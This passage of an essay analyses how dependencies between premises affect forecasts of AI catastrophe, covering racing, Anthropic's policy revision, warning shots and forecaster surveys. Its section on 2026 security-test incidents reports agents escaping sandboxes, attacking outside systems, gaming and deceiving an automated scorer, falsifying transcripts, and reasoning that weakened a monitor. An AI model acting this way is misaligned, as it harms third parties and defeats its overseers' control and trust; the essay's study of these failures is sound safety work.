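The total chance of failure is 5.9%, and about 68% of it comes from the 5% of worlds with both conditions. Across all worlds, a race triples the chance of failure, from 2.9% to 8.9%. Races do no harm in easy worlds, so someone who studied only those worlds would not see this effect.

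Studying each condition separately doesn't help much either. Suppose a forecaster learns the effect of racing from worlds with easy alignment, where racing has no effect, and the effect of hard alignment from worlds without a race, where it raises the risk of failure from 1% to 20%. Combining the two effects, the forecaster would expect a 20% chance of failure in hard worlds with a race, when the true chance is 80%. The total estimated risk would be 2.9%, about half the true figure.

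The interaction also affects how premises depend on one another. Suppose two premises each have the probabilities in the table and are independent within each row. Multiplying their overall probabilities gives 0.35%, but both are true in 3.4% of worlds. A forecaster who sorted worlds only by how hard alignment is and multiplied within each of the two groups would get 2.5%. That corrects most of the error, but correcting the rest requires sorting by racing too.

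Collider bias appears here too. Hard alignment and racing are unrelated across all worlds, but among the worlds with a failure their odds ratio is 4.

### Whether the three conditions occur together

If hard alignment and racing tend to occur together, the risk is higher. With the overall shares of hard worlds and of races unchanged, the chance of failure rises from 5.9% to 7.7% if 80% of hard worlds have a race instead of 50%. It falls to 4.1% if only 20% do.

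Fast progress and racing probably reinforce each other. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes AI companies as in an outright race for market share and investors' cash, and the money they raise pays for faster development. Fast progress can also make a race more decisive, because a lead of a few months may become a large gap in capability if improvement compounds. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, decisive races are usually more dangerous.

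*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains a small example of how racing can hide fast progress. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its staff had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could accelerate other developers. That may have been responsible, since publishing it could have sped up the whole field, but it left governments and outside researchers knowing less about the pace of progress than Anthropic did.

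Fast progress could also reduce racing, if it alarms rivals enough to cooperate. Some evidence for this is that Amodei cited faster progress as one of his two reasons for proposing that the industry slow down, and Karpf notes that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favourably.

The link with hard alignment is less clear. A race can change how much time and money developers spend on alignment, but not how hard it fundamentally is. A forecaster who counts "too little time" both as part of hard alignment and as an effect of fast progress counts it twice. The link may even be negative. Companies hand research over to AI systems only if those systems do roughly what they are asked, so rapid automation is some evidence that everyday obedience isn't very hard to achieve. It is weak evidence about faults that stay hidden in everyday work. There is good reason to expect fast progress and racing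 to occur together, but not much reason to expect either to be more common where alignment is fundamentally hard.

### Anthropic's change to its pause commitments

The clearest public example of competition affecting a safety commitment is Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy, first published in 2023, had required stronger safeguards for more capable models. As Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it implied that the company would pause development and deployment if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment and moved the most demanding safeguards into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic said it could not promise to follow alone.

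The policy attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also pointed to a political climate hostile to regulation and to tests too ambiguous to make a strong public case for action. Some of the safeguards might have been impossible for a single company. For example, the research organisation RAND calls the strictest standard for protecting a model from theft "currently not possible".

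Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would reach the next thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build the required protections in that time without pausing or nearly pausing, and thought a unilateral pause would probably be counterproductive. But he said the revision mainly corrected design flaws. One was that declaring a threshold crossed would trigger very burdensome requirements, which put pressure on the people assessing the risk.

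This reasoning combines all the conditions in the invented example. Anthropic might have had time to build the protections if progress had been slower, would have needed less time if they had been cheaper, and could have waited if its rivals had cooperated. In May 2025, by contrast, it adopted a less demanding set of safeguards by itself, at what it called reasonable cost, despite the same competitors. Competition made little difference until safety became expensive, and then it changed the company's promises. However, the expensive safeguards were largely for security against theft and misuse, so the case shows how a company responds to a high safety tax in general, not to hard alignment specifically.

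According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who followed the matter closely thought that Anthropic had broken its commitments, and some concluded that safety promises from AI companies were worthless. A commenter on Karnofsky's post recalled that Anthropic employees had called the policy an explicit commitment that people should hold the company to. Karnofsky addressed this kind of complaint in the post itself, where he wrote that the policy had always allowed for revision if rivals didn't make similar commitments. He accepted, however, that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that the policy was binding.

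Williams and Freund argue more specifically that dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They also argue that a pause would have been a more credible signal of danger than a published risk report, and that a company that blames a collective action problem should push harder for regulation. Their overall view is still fairly positive, because Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, promised regular risk reports, and was honest about a commitment it probably would not have kept.

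Their doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused limits what a forecaster can learn from the episode. If Anthropic was never going to keep its old promise, dropping it changed the company's behaviour less than its stated policy. Dropping it may even have improved one safeguard while weakening another, since staff who no longer face a pause have less reason to understate a risk. In its November 2026 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, so some room for disagreement over thresholds remained.

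Version 3.0 still commits Anthropic to delaying a highly capable model if the company can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only under certain conditions. One is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. Another is strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make the same argument about its own model. In a close race against less careful rivals, neither condition holds, and Anthropic has not promised to wait.

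## When visible danger makes people more careful

Danger can also make people slow down. If a developer sees a model misbehave, or a government sees one do serious damage, they may delay, restrict or shut down the model. The truth of one premise would then make a later premise less likely. The difficulty of alignment and racing, by contrast, tend to make several premises more likely together.

Caution could prevent catastrophe at several stages. Models with obvious faults are less likely to reach customers, and a trillion-dollar disaster may prompt governments to intervene before the damage grows into Disempowerment. Alarming capabilities may also lead rivals to agree to slow down when none of them would risk doing so alone, which would give safety research more time.

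A forecaster who overlooks these reactions will set the later probabilities too high. Suppose someone estimates the chance that people fail to regain control by picturing a public that pays as little attention to AI as it does today. If a trillion-dollar disaster would end that inattention, the estimate is too high, and so is the product of the probabilities. But lowering Carlsmith's 65% for Power-Seeking because of warning shots would count caution twice, since that figure already allows for them.

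### What a warning shot has to achieve

A warning shot reduces the risk only if people see the failure while they can still reverse the damage. They also have to diagnose the cause correctly, because a team that mistakes a misaligned model for a badly configured server will fix the server and leave the model as it is. And someone with the power to stop has to be willing to do so.

Bentham's Bulldog assigns a 60% probability to a demanding kind of shutdown after near misses. In Harms's paraphrase, which Bentham's Bulldog accepted, people catch the systems being scary, shut them down, ban them worldwide, and slow development until researchers solve alignment. A company switching off one model would be only the start of this process.

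Each feature of a dangerous world threatens a different part of this process. If a system conceals its misalignment and behaves well until it is strong enough to win, people see no small failures to learn from. Fast progress may bring a stronger model before anyone understands why the last one failed, and racing makes companies less willing to stop.

Caution may therefore be weakest where people need it most. Warnings would probably work well if faults were obvious, progress was gradual and competition was mild. If faults stay hidden and companies are racing, the negative link between premises might barely exist, so little would offset the positive links.

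### Why optimists expect near misses

Bentham's Bulldog answers the worry about concealment by arguing that an AI able to kill everyone would probably have had near misses first, when it tried something nefarious before reaching its full capacity. Optimists can add that hiding one's aims is a skill, and a system may try it before it is good at it. Companies also run thousands of copies of a model, and people would need to notice a slip by only one of them to discover the secret.

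Harms thinks that existing models mostly look friendly because they are too weak to do real harm. If so, their good behaviour is not very reassuring. But his view also suggests that faults should become more visible as models get stronger, which helps the optimists.

Their reply depends on there being a period when systems are strong enough to do visible harm but too weak to take over. Gradual progress would make that period long, while fast progress could cut it to months or weeks. The reply is also less convincing about racing, since a near miss that everyone notices does not by itself give any company a reason to stop first. Optimists would say that after a serious scare, companies and governments will accept sacrifices they would have refused before. Events in 2026 offer a partial test of this claim.

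### The security-test incidents of 2026

Four leading developers disclosed in 2026 that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

| Developer | What happened | How it became public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | In July, about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data | Hugging Face disclosed the activity on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July |
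| Anthropic | Four Claude models entered real systems in separate incidents, the earliest known one in January | Anthropic reported three incidents on 30 July and the fourth in September |
| Meta | One model hacked another company | Meta confirmed it on 5 August |
| Google | In May, Gemini models entered three companies' systems | Google confirmed it in September, after a report in the Wall Street Journal |

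The OpenAI case was the most elaborate. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing agents on 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which none of its models had ever solved. It had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet, but they turned a server for software packages into a message board and used further flaws in it to get online. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board. Many had impossible tasks and wanted to trick the automated scorer. They attacked Hugging Face largely to find out how the scorer worked, trying to get past a check that OpenAI's version didn't make.

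Human configuration errors led to the Meta and Anthropic incidents, whereas OpenAI's agents found an unknown vulnerability themselves, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Anthropic's testers told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did. Claude Mythos 5 then uploaded a malicious package to the main public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target.

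An outside firm, Irregular, built the tests in all four Anthropic incidents. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that Irregular was also running the test in which Gemini got onto the open web. So two competing developers had similar failures partly because they relied on the same contractor, a small, real example of a common cause.

### How well people saw and read the warnings

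People eventually noticed these failures, but often late. Anthropic didn't find the January incident until August, because its first search, of about 141,000 test runs, had missed the relevant records. It later widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That supports the optimists' view that present systems are poor at hiding what they do, but people can only catch them where they are monitoring.

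OpenAI's staff had more trouble interpreting the warnings correctly. One team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents using the board, but the staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). When the agents' activity crashed the package server in early July, the security team closed one route of attack, rebuilt the server and let testing resume. The rebuild happened to wipe the message board, and by 8 July the agents had made a new one. The people handling the outage had treated it as a security fault in a server, without knowing that the agents were working together.

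Anthropic's first account was also too reassuring. In July the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. By September it had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards that belief. Investigators reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record, changing the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more readily but kept attacking. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

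The same biased reasoning also weakened a safeguard. When Anthropic tested one of its AI monitors on the Mythos 5 record, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, compared with about 50% when the model's written reasoning was removed. This is direct coupling, because the fault that made the model dangerous also made the danger harder for the monitor to detect. However, Anthropic found that its new blocking monitors reliably caught such behaviour.

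### What the companies changed

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company also began monitoring many more of its training runs and tests. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models, which is a substantial amount for a company in a race to devote to safety.

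It isn't clear how much of this was a response to the attack. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety concerns, but also that the company described the new safeguards as "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". OpenAI had separately found that an upcoming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities, and its policy committed it to pausing in that case. That commitment may partly explain the pause. This counts somewhat against the idea that companies in a race always abandon such commitments, although a two-week pause is a much smaller sacrifice than the one Anthropic stopped promising in February.

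Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar pattern of short pauses and lasting safeguards. The company paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused internal ones, and stopped its riskier training environments for several weeks. Most training had resumed by the end of August. The company also added a monitor that blocks escape attempts as they happen, and asked outside testers to confirm that every challenge is solvable.

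Some of Anthropic's earlier decisions may be better evidence of caution, because no public scandal forced them. In February it threw away three days of training after seeing a model learn to game its rewards. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month because flawed environments were arriving faster than staff could review them. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work. Even so, some reviewers dismissed correct warnings about flawed environments as false alarms.

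Meta first responded by investigating and promising a full retrospective, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026). Google confirmed its incidents four months after they happened.

Newer models have behaved better in tests based on these events. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of trials, while Astra never did. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% and 33% for two newer models. These large improvements suggest that developers can fix faults once they know about them. But OpenAI had concentrated on teaching Astra to stay within its authorised scope, so the test covers what it was trained to do. Anthropic had not been tracking biased reasoning closely until it investigated the incidents, so it can't credit its models' improvement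 to the warning.

### Petitions, bills and talks

Much of the remaining response consisted of statements. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reports that in July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asks the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The signatories acknowledged that no company could realistically slow down alone, a problem that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) treats as central to the debate.

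Support on this scale makes an agreement easier to imagine, but the petition itself didn't slow anything. Three weeks later, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were staging releases and slowing some work, but not stopping.

The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) published a letter about the Meta incident, arguing that the country could not wait for "a more consequential incident" before setting federal standards for testing. Proposals in Congress seem to have become stronger during the year. An earlier House bill would have made frontier developers hire licensed auditors, but according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, it apparently could not force a company to follow the auditors' advice. By early December, members had put forward three major proposals that would let the government block dangerous models,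 according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None had become law, so they had not yet changed what developers could do.

The United States also announced a regular AI dialogue with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents, as Axios reported in September in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). After the two presidents met again in November, Donald Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). An incident channel could help each side interpret the other's failures correctly, but it doesn't limit what either side builds.

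### Why small incidents are weak evidence about large ones

The companies paused for only weeks in 2026, and they could make most of the repairs without giving up a product. After a much larger failure, the safe response might be to stop for years. A company willing to pause for weeks and make repairs may still refuse to stop for years, especially if its rivals carry on.

Stopping was also easy in practice, because the developers still controlled the computers the agents ran on. The incidents reveal little about what happens when agents try to deceive people. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to hide evidence. OpenAI's agents falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, but in the cases they saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer. A system trying to deceive its developers might have left much less evidence.

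The evidence is also weaker than the number of incidents suggests. Anthropic began its search because of OpenAI's disclosure, and Irregular links the Anthropic and Google cases, so the four cases are not independent evidence of how companies behave. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major developers and wants companies to log such cases and investigate the worst ones. Better records would help, but like the current evidence, they would leave out failures that nobody noticed.

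None of this shows that people would respond badly to a larger incident. An incident that killed people or shut down a power grid would frighten voters and governments far more than a stolen data set, and might lead to laws that the events of 2026 did not. Forecasters can reasonably lower the probabilities of the later premises for worlds in which failures are visible and easy to correct, but the incidents give them very little reason to do so for worlds in which a system hides its faults until it is hard to stop.

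## What forecasters' own numbers show

A forecaster can know every mechanism that links the premises and still give conditional probabilities that ignore those mechanisms. The argument about whether this happens began with an election. Published estimates provide some evidence, most of it indirect.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to pass and gave him at best a 50% chance at each. By the following March Trump had passed four. Silver's reasoning implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave him 74%.

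In a 2016 Facebook post, Yudkowsky used this case to illustrate what he named the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone lists stages on the way to an outcome, gives each a probability, multiplies them, and ends up with a very small number. He blamed three problems:

1. People multiply unconditional probabilities. Even those who know better find it hard to change their later numbers enough when they only imagine the earlier stages happening.
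2. They overlook other ways of reaching the outcome, so some of the listed stages aren't really necessary.
3. They prefer probabilities near the middle, so each extra stage lowers the product. A motivated sceptic will be tempted to add more.

The third problem is easy to underestimate. The markets' 74% required something like a 90% chance at one remaining stage and 80% at the other. A pundit who gave those numbers would have sounded overconfident. Someone who never gives a stage more than 80% can't give a ten-stage outcome more than 11%. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a reference article based on the post, adds an example of the second problem. Trump won so many delegates in the fifth stage that the convention fight Silver had listed as the sixth never took place.

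An invented example shows how 50% could be a fair estimate for a single stage but give the wrong total when multiplied across stages. Suppose there was a 20% chance that Trump was a strong candidate, who would pass any given stage with 90% probability, and an 80% chance that he was a weak one, who would pass with 40% probability. His average chance at a stage is then 50%. But once he has passed four stages, the probability that he is strong rises from 20% to 86%, and his chance of passing the last two is 72%, close to what the markets gave. His chance of passing all six was 11% at the outset, seven times the 1.6% obtained by multiplying six 50% chances. This is the same level shift as in the 5% example, with a strong candidate in place of a dangerous world.

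One election can't show that the method usually fails. People remember Silver's estimate because Trump won, and nobody would cite it if Trump had dropped out in Iowa. Arbital accepts that a low probability in advance may have been reasonable, but criticizes the 50% for the later stages.

The same mistake can make AI risk look too high. Harms imagines someone who gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years, mostly because 99% feels reasonable for a distant year. Multiplying those yearly chances leaves a 63% chance that everyone dies. The direction of the error depends on which outcome the forecaster splits into stages. Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, thought survival was the outcome that needed many things to go right. His own figures for a three-premise version of Carlsmith's argument were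 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%, and he thought even that was too low.

### Kaufman's reply

Yudkowsky most harshly criticized a calculation by the blogger Jeff Kaufman about cryonics, which is freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that his probabilities were already conditional, as a footnote explained. For example, his figure for the cryonics company going out of business was the chance that it would fail given that society had not collapsed.

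He also answered the other charges. He knew of no alternative route to revival that was likely enough to matter. He agreed that an early version of his list had too many "other" categories, which together gave a 75% chance of failure, but he had since corrected this. He said he was not a motivated sceptic, since he wanted cryonics to work and had decided beforehand what probability would persuade him to sign up.

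Kaufman conceded that it is very hard to imagine having seen the earlier stages happen, and called this a reason to take such predictions less seriously. He had tried to take those stages into account. For instance, he thought the cost of running a simulated person was unlikely to be an obstacle, because a world that had reached that point would probably have very cheap computers.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's post doubted that Kaufman had allowed for enough dependence between the steps. Kaufman's numbers implied only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also pay for research on revival. The commenter thought that nine of the ten remaining probabilities of failure should then be lower. Harms made the same kind of objection to Bentham's Bulldog, who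 had also said that his figures were conditional.

Kaufman defended the method in general by pointing to businesses, which estimate how many visitors will become customers by multiplying the rate at each step. Another commenter recalled that the best forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, broke questions down this way all the time. The business example works partly because a shop can measure conditional rates directly, for instance by counting how many of the people who reached the checkout went on to pay. A forecaster of AI catastrophe has to rely on imagination to estimate the conditional rates.

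The chain rule still holds. A commenter on the forum LessWrong complained that readers had focused on the fallacy's name and forgotten the mistakes it refers to, which are treating optional stages as required and failing to condition properly. As an example of proper conditioning, the commenter said that if AI developers noticed and fixed three problems only after each had appeared, we should think them less likely to prevent the fourth.

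### Why a surprising world is hard to imagine

An essay on LessWrong suggests two reasons why people adjust their probabilities for later premises too little when they suppose that earlier ones are true. One is that the same general belief often influences several estimates. Someone who trusts companies to act sensibly may give low probabilities both to Alignment Difficulty, which requires that dangerous systems look attractive to deploy, and to Power-Seeking. When asked to suppose that Alignment Difficulty is true, this person accepts the premise but keeps the trust in companies that made it seem unlikely, so their estimate for Power-Seeking barely changes.

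The other reason is that a forecaster who has been wrong about three premises has some grounds to trust whoever disagreed and was right, even without understanding that person's reasoning. The essay compares this to a trader who loses money betting against Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday. By Thursday the trader should hesitate to bet against Boeing, even if the argument for doing so is new.

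The optimist gives every premise 20% and the pessimist gives every premise 80%, so someone who trusts them equally starts at 50% for each premise. After three premises turn out true, that person should be 98% sure that the pessimist is the better guide, and should give the fourth premise 79%. Few people who merely suppose three premises true would raise their estimate for the fourth that far.

When something actually happens, forecasters also learn details that help explain it. By March 2016 anyone could see Trump's crowds, his polling and the rivals who had dropped out, which all helped explain why he might keep winning. A forecaster who only supposes that Trump has passed four stages has to invent the explanation.

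These are plausible explanations for a bias, but they don't establish that staged estimates are usually too low. The essay's author believes they are, but had seen no good evidence from track records.

### A survey with the answers shuffled

A 2022 survey comes closer to measuring the effect. A health economist ran it for an essay contest held by the Future Fund, a grant-maker, and received answers from 42 readers of LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum and the blog Astral Codex Ten. Fourteen of them considered themselves at least marginally expert. The questions followed Carlsmith's premises but dropped the 2070 deadline, assumed that advanced AI would be built, and added a step excluding disasters that people deliberately tell an AI to cause.

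To show how widely opinions on each step varied, the economist created 5,000 artificial respondents by drawing an answer to each question at random. One of them might combine Alice's answer on incentives with Bob's on alignment and Carol's on containment. This shuffling makes the answers independent, because it removes any tendency for the same person to answer high or low throughout. A reader therefore suggested multiplying together each real person's own answers and comparing those products with the result.

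| | Simple mean of the products | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Answers shuffled between people | about 9.6% | 1.6% |
| Each person's answers kept together | about 17.3% | about 2.3% |

Keeping each person's answers together raised the mean risk by 80%, even though the correlations between answers had seemed small. The economist found somewhat more correlation than chance would produce, mostly involving whether alignment turns out to be easy, and wasn't very concerned about it. A critic who had expected worse found the correlations reassuring.

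Small correlations can have this effect because six questions form 15 pairs. If each pair raises the average product by 4%, together they multiply it by 1.04¹⁵, an increase of about 80%. As a rough guide, a correlation of 0.16 adds 4% when the typical spread of answers to a question is half their average.

Some of the gap probably has another cause, however. The economist warned that the two rows would not match perfectly even without correlation, because some people had skipped questions. The geometric means suggest that this matters. To find the geometric mean of n numbers, one multiplies them and takes the nth root. If everyone answers every question, the geometric mean of people's products equals the product of the geometric means for each question, whoever gave which answer. Shuffling should therefore leave it almost unchanged, apart from random variation. (The economist's essay averaged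 odds instead of probabilities, so this is only approximately true here.)

But the geometric mean also rose, by about 44%, and correlation can explain little of that. If missing answers inflated the simple mean by a similar factor, correlation would account for an increase of only about 25%. That is a guess, but it suggests that 80% is more likely a high estimate of correlation's effect than a typical one.

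The economist concluded that shuffling might be lowering the result by about half. Given that estimates of AI risk are uncertain by a factor of ten or more, this seemed too large to dismiss but too small to invalidate the approach. That is a fair judgement about the average.

The essay's main conclusion, that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%, is harder to accept. About half of the artificial respondents had products below 3%, but each one mixes several people's opinions, so that fraction isn't the share of possible worlds with low risk. The economist also defended the method by merging steps that might be redundant, which left the geometric mean largely unchanged. Merging each person's answers to two questions can hardly change a geometric mean, so this check was unlikely to reveal a problem with dependence.

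### Correlations among Carlsmith's reviewers

The LessWrong essay on the fallacy includes a similar analysis of probabilities from reviewers of Carlsmith's report. Its author converted each reviewer's probabilities to log odds, which spread out values near 0% and 100%, and calculated the correlation between every pair of premises. Of the 15 correlations, 13 were positive. If each had been equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others, the chance of 13 or more being positive would have been 0.4%.

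The author advised readers to put almost no trust in this figure. The 15 correlations all come from the same few people, so they are not independent. A single reviewer who is unusually worried about everything can raise them all, so 13 positive results may be little more evidence than one. The author also admitted that they might have left the analysis out of the essay if it had pointed the other way.

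Some choices about the data could also have strengthened the pattern. The analysis left out one anonymous reviewer. Soares had answered a version with three premises, so the analysis split each of his two 95% figures evenly over several of Carlsmith's premises, which gave him about 97% or 98% on five of the six. He may well hold such views, but the even split would hide it if he doubted some of those premises more than others.

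### The superforecasters' estimates

Carlsmith's *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* records that the forecasting company Good Judgment later collected reviews and forecasts from a larger group, 21 superforecasters (people with excellent records of forecasting world events). They worked alone, then challenged one another's views on a shared platform. The table gives their median final forecasts from May 2023 beside Carlsmith's original figures.

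| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters' median | Product of the medians so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Alignment Difficulty | 40% | 58% | 42% |
| Power-Seeking | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters' medians for the six premises multiply to about 0.2%, but their median for all six together was 1%. A product of medians need not equal the median of the forecasters' individual products, so this gap does not prove that they failed to condition properly on each premise.

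Suppose three forecasters each assess two premises. The first gives 90% and 10%, the second gives 10% and 90%, and the third gives 10% to both. The median for each premise is 10%, and the product of these medians is 1%. But the forecasters' own products are 9%, 9% and 1%, with a median of 9%. This is nine times the product of the medians, even though each forecaster multiplied correctly and their answers on the two premises are negatively correlated. With different answers, the median of the products could be lower than the product of the medians.

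Good Judgment's survey asked forecasters whether multiplying their probabilities for the premises gave a significantly different answer from estimating the chance of catastrophe directly, and in which direction. This compares two numbers from the same person, so it avoids the problem with medians. A forecaster whose direct estimate is higher may have set the probabilities of the later premises too low, although the direct estimate could equally be the mistaken one.

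The superforecasters also gave a 40% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will exist by 2070 and, if it does, a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. Together these imply at least a 2.4% chance of such a catastrophe. That is higher than the 1% estimate, but the question allows 130 more years and isn't limited to Carlsmith's route. The difference is consistent with the six premises having lowered the 1% estimate, but the later date could also explain it.

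### Temperament and the structure of the world

The correlations in both surveys might reflect temperament and provide little evidence about AI, even if better data confirmed them. Respondents could give high answers throughout because they generally worry about technology, or low ones because they generally expect things to work out.

Differences in general outlook could easily produce gaps as large as those surveys find. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. If each group had reached its total by multiplying the probabilities of six premises, the concerned group would have averaged about 76% per premise and the sceptical group about 33%. A moderate difference in outlook, applied to all six premises, would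 therefore be enough to produce the 170-fold difference between the totals.

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises and far more optimistic about the last three, so a single scale from optimism to pessimism doesn't fit all the forecasts. They apparently expected alignment to be difficult but doubted that the resulting systems would do enormous damage. This looks more like a particular view of how societies cope with dangerous technology than general optimism.

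Misunderstandings can also affect correlations, and some people in the 2022 survey understood "alignment" differently. A respondent who counts every minor fault as misalignment will say that alignment is very hard, and may then say that misaligned systems will rarely seek power. The two answers would then look negatively related, even though the respondent might expect the same future as someone with a narrower definition of misalignment.

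Shuffling answers among respondents is right only for errors that vary unpredictably from one question to the next. The reader who proposed the comparison with real respondents suggested shuffling if the correlations mainly reflect errors of reasoning, and keeping each person's answers together if they reflect how the world works. But temperament affects all of a person's answers in the same direction. Someone who doesn't know whether to trust the worried people or the calm ones should therefore keep each person's answers together and average the totals, as with the optimist and the pessimist.

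To learn what forecasters think about dependence, researchers have to ask each person about the same outcome under different conditions. A pessimist may give higher numbers under every condition, but the differences between those numbers show how much that person thinks the conditions matter.

### Forecasts for slow and rapid progress

Several recent surveys do this for the speed of AI progress. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), superforecasters gave an 8% chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had made between 2018 and 2024. When asked to assume that AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects, they gave 18%. That assumption more than doubled their estimate and brought it close to the 20% that forecasters who focus on AI had given without it.

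The most relevant figures for catastrophe come from a panel survey carried out in May and June 2026 and reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Panelists gave forecasts for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The survey defined a catastrophe as an AI-related event that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. Such an event need not involve permanent loss of control.

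| Catastrophe by | Median expert, slow progress | Median expert, rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves governments and society less time to adapt. Some also expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything reached the 10% threshold. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Compared with the table, this suggests that the panel expects most such events to stop well short of catastrophe.

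Pessimism alone would not explain the increase, because the same people answered for both scenarios. The panel's later answers also make a general dislike of fast progress a less likely explanation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that forecasters thought rapid progress could add ten years to life expectancy and prevent over a million deaths from disease. They seem to think faster progress increases both the possible benefits and the possible harms.

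The fivefold increase suggests that experts think speed matters, but it doesn't show how many premises speed affects. In a slow world, dangerous systems may not exist by 2030. If that fully explained the increase, speed would change only one premise, and multiplying the premises' average probabilities would still give the right answer. The ratio is still five in 2100, when slow worlds have had 70 more years to develop such systems, which suggests that experts also think a rapid transition is harder to survive. But they may expect some slow worlds never to develop them.

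Even if speed affected every premise, a fivefold difference would imply only a modest error. Six premises that speed raised equally would each need to be only about 1.3 times as likely in rapid worlds as in slow ones to produce that difference. If the two kinds of world were equally common, the true probability that all six hold would be about 1.27 times the product of their average probabilities. In the 5% example, the true probability was 158 times the product, because each premise was 4.5 times as likely in dangerous worlds. So experts' own numbers imply that speed creates far less dependence than there is in that example, unless the experts too have failed to imagine the rapid world fully.

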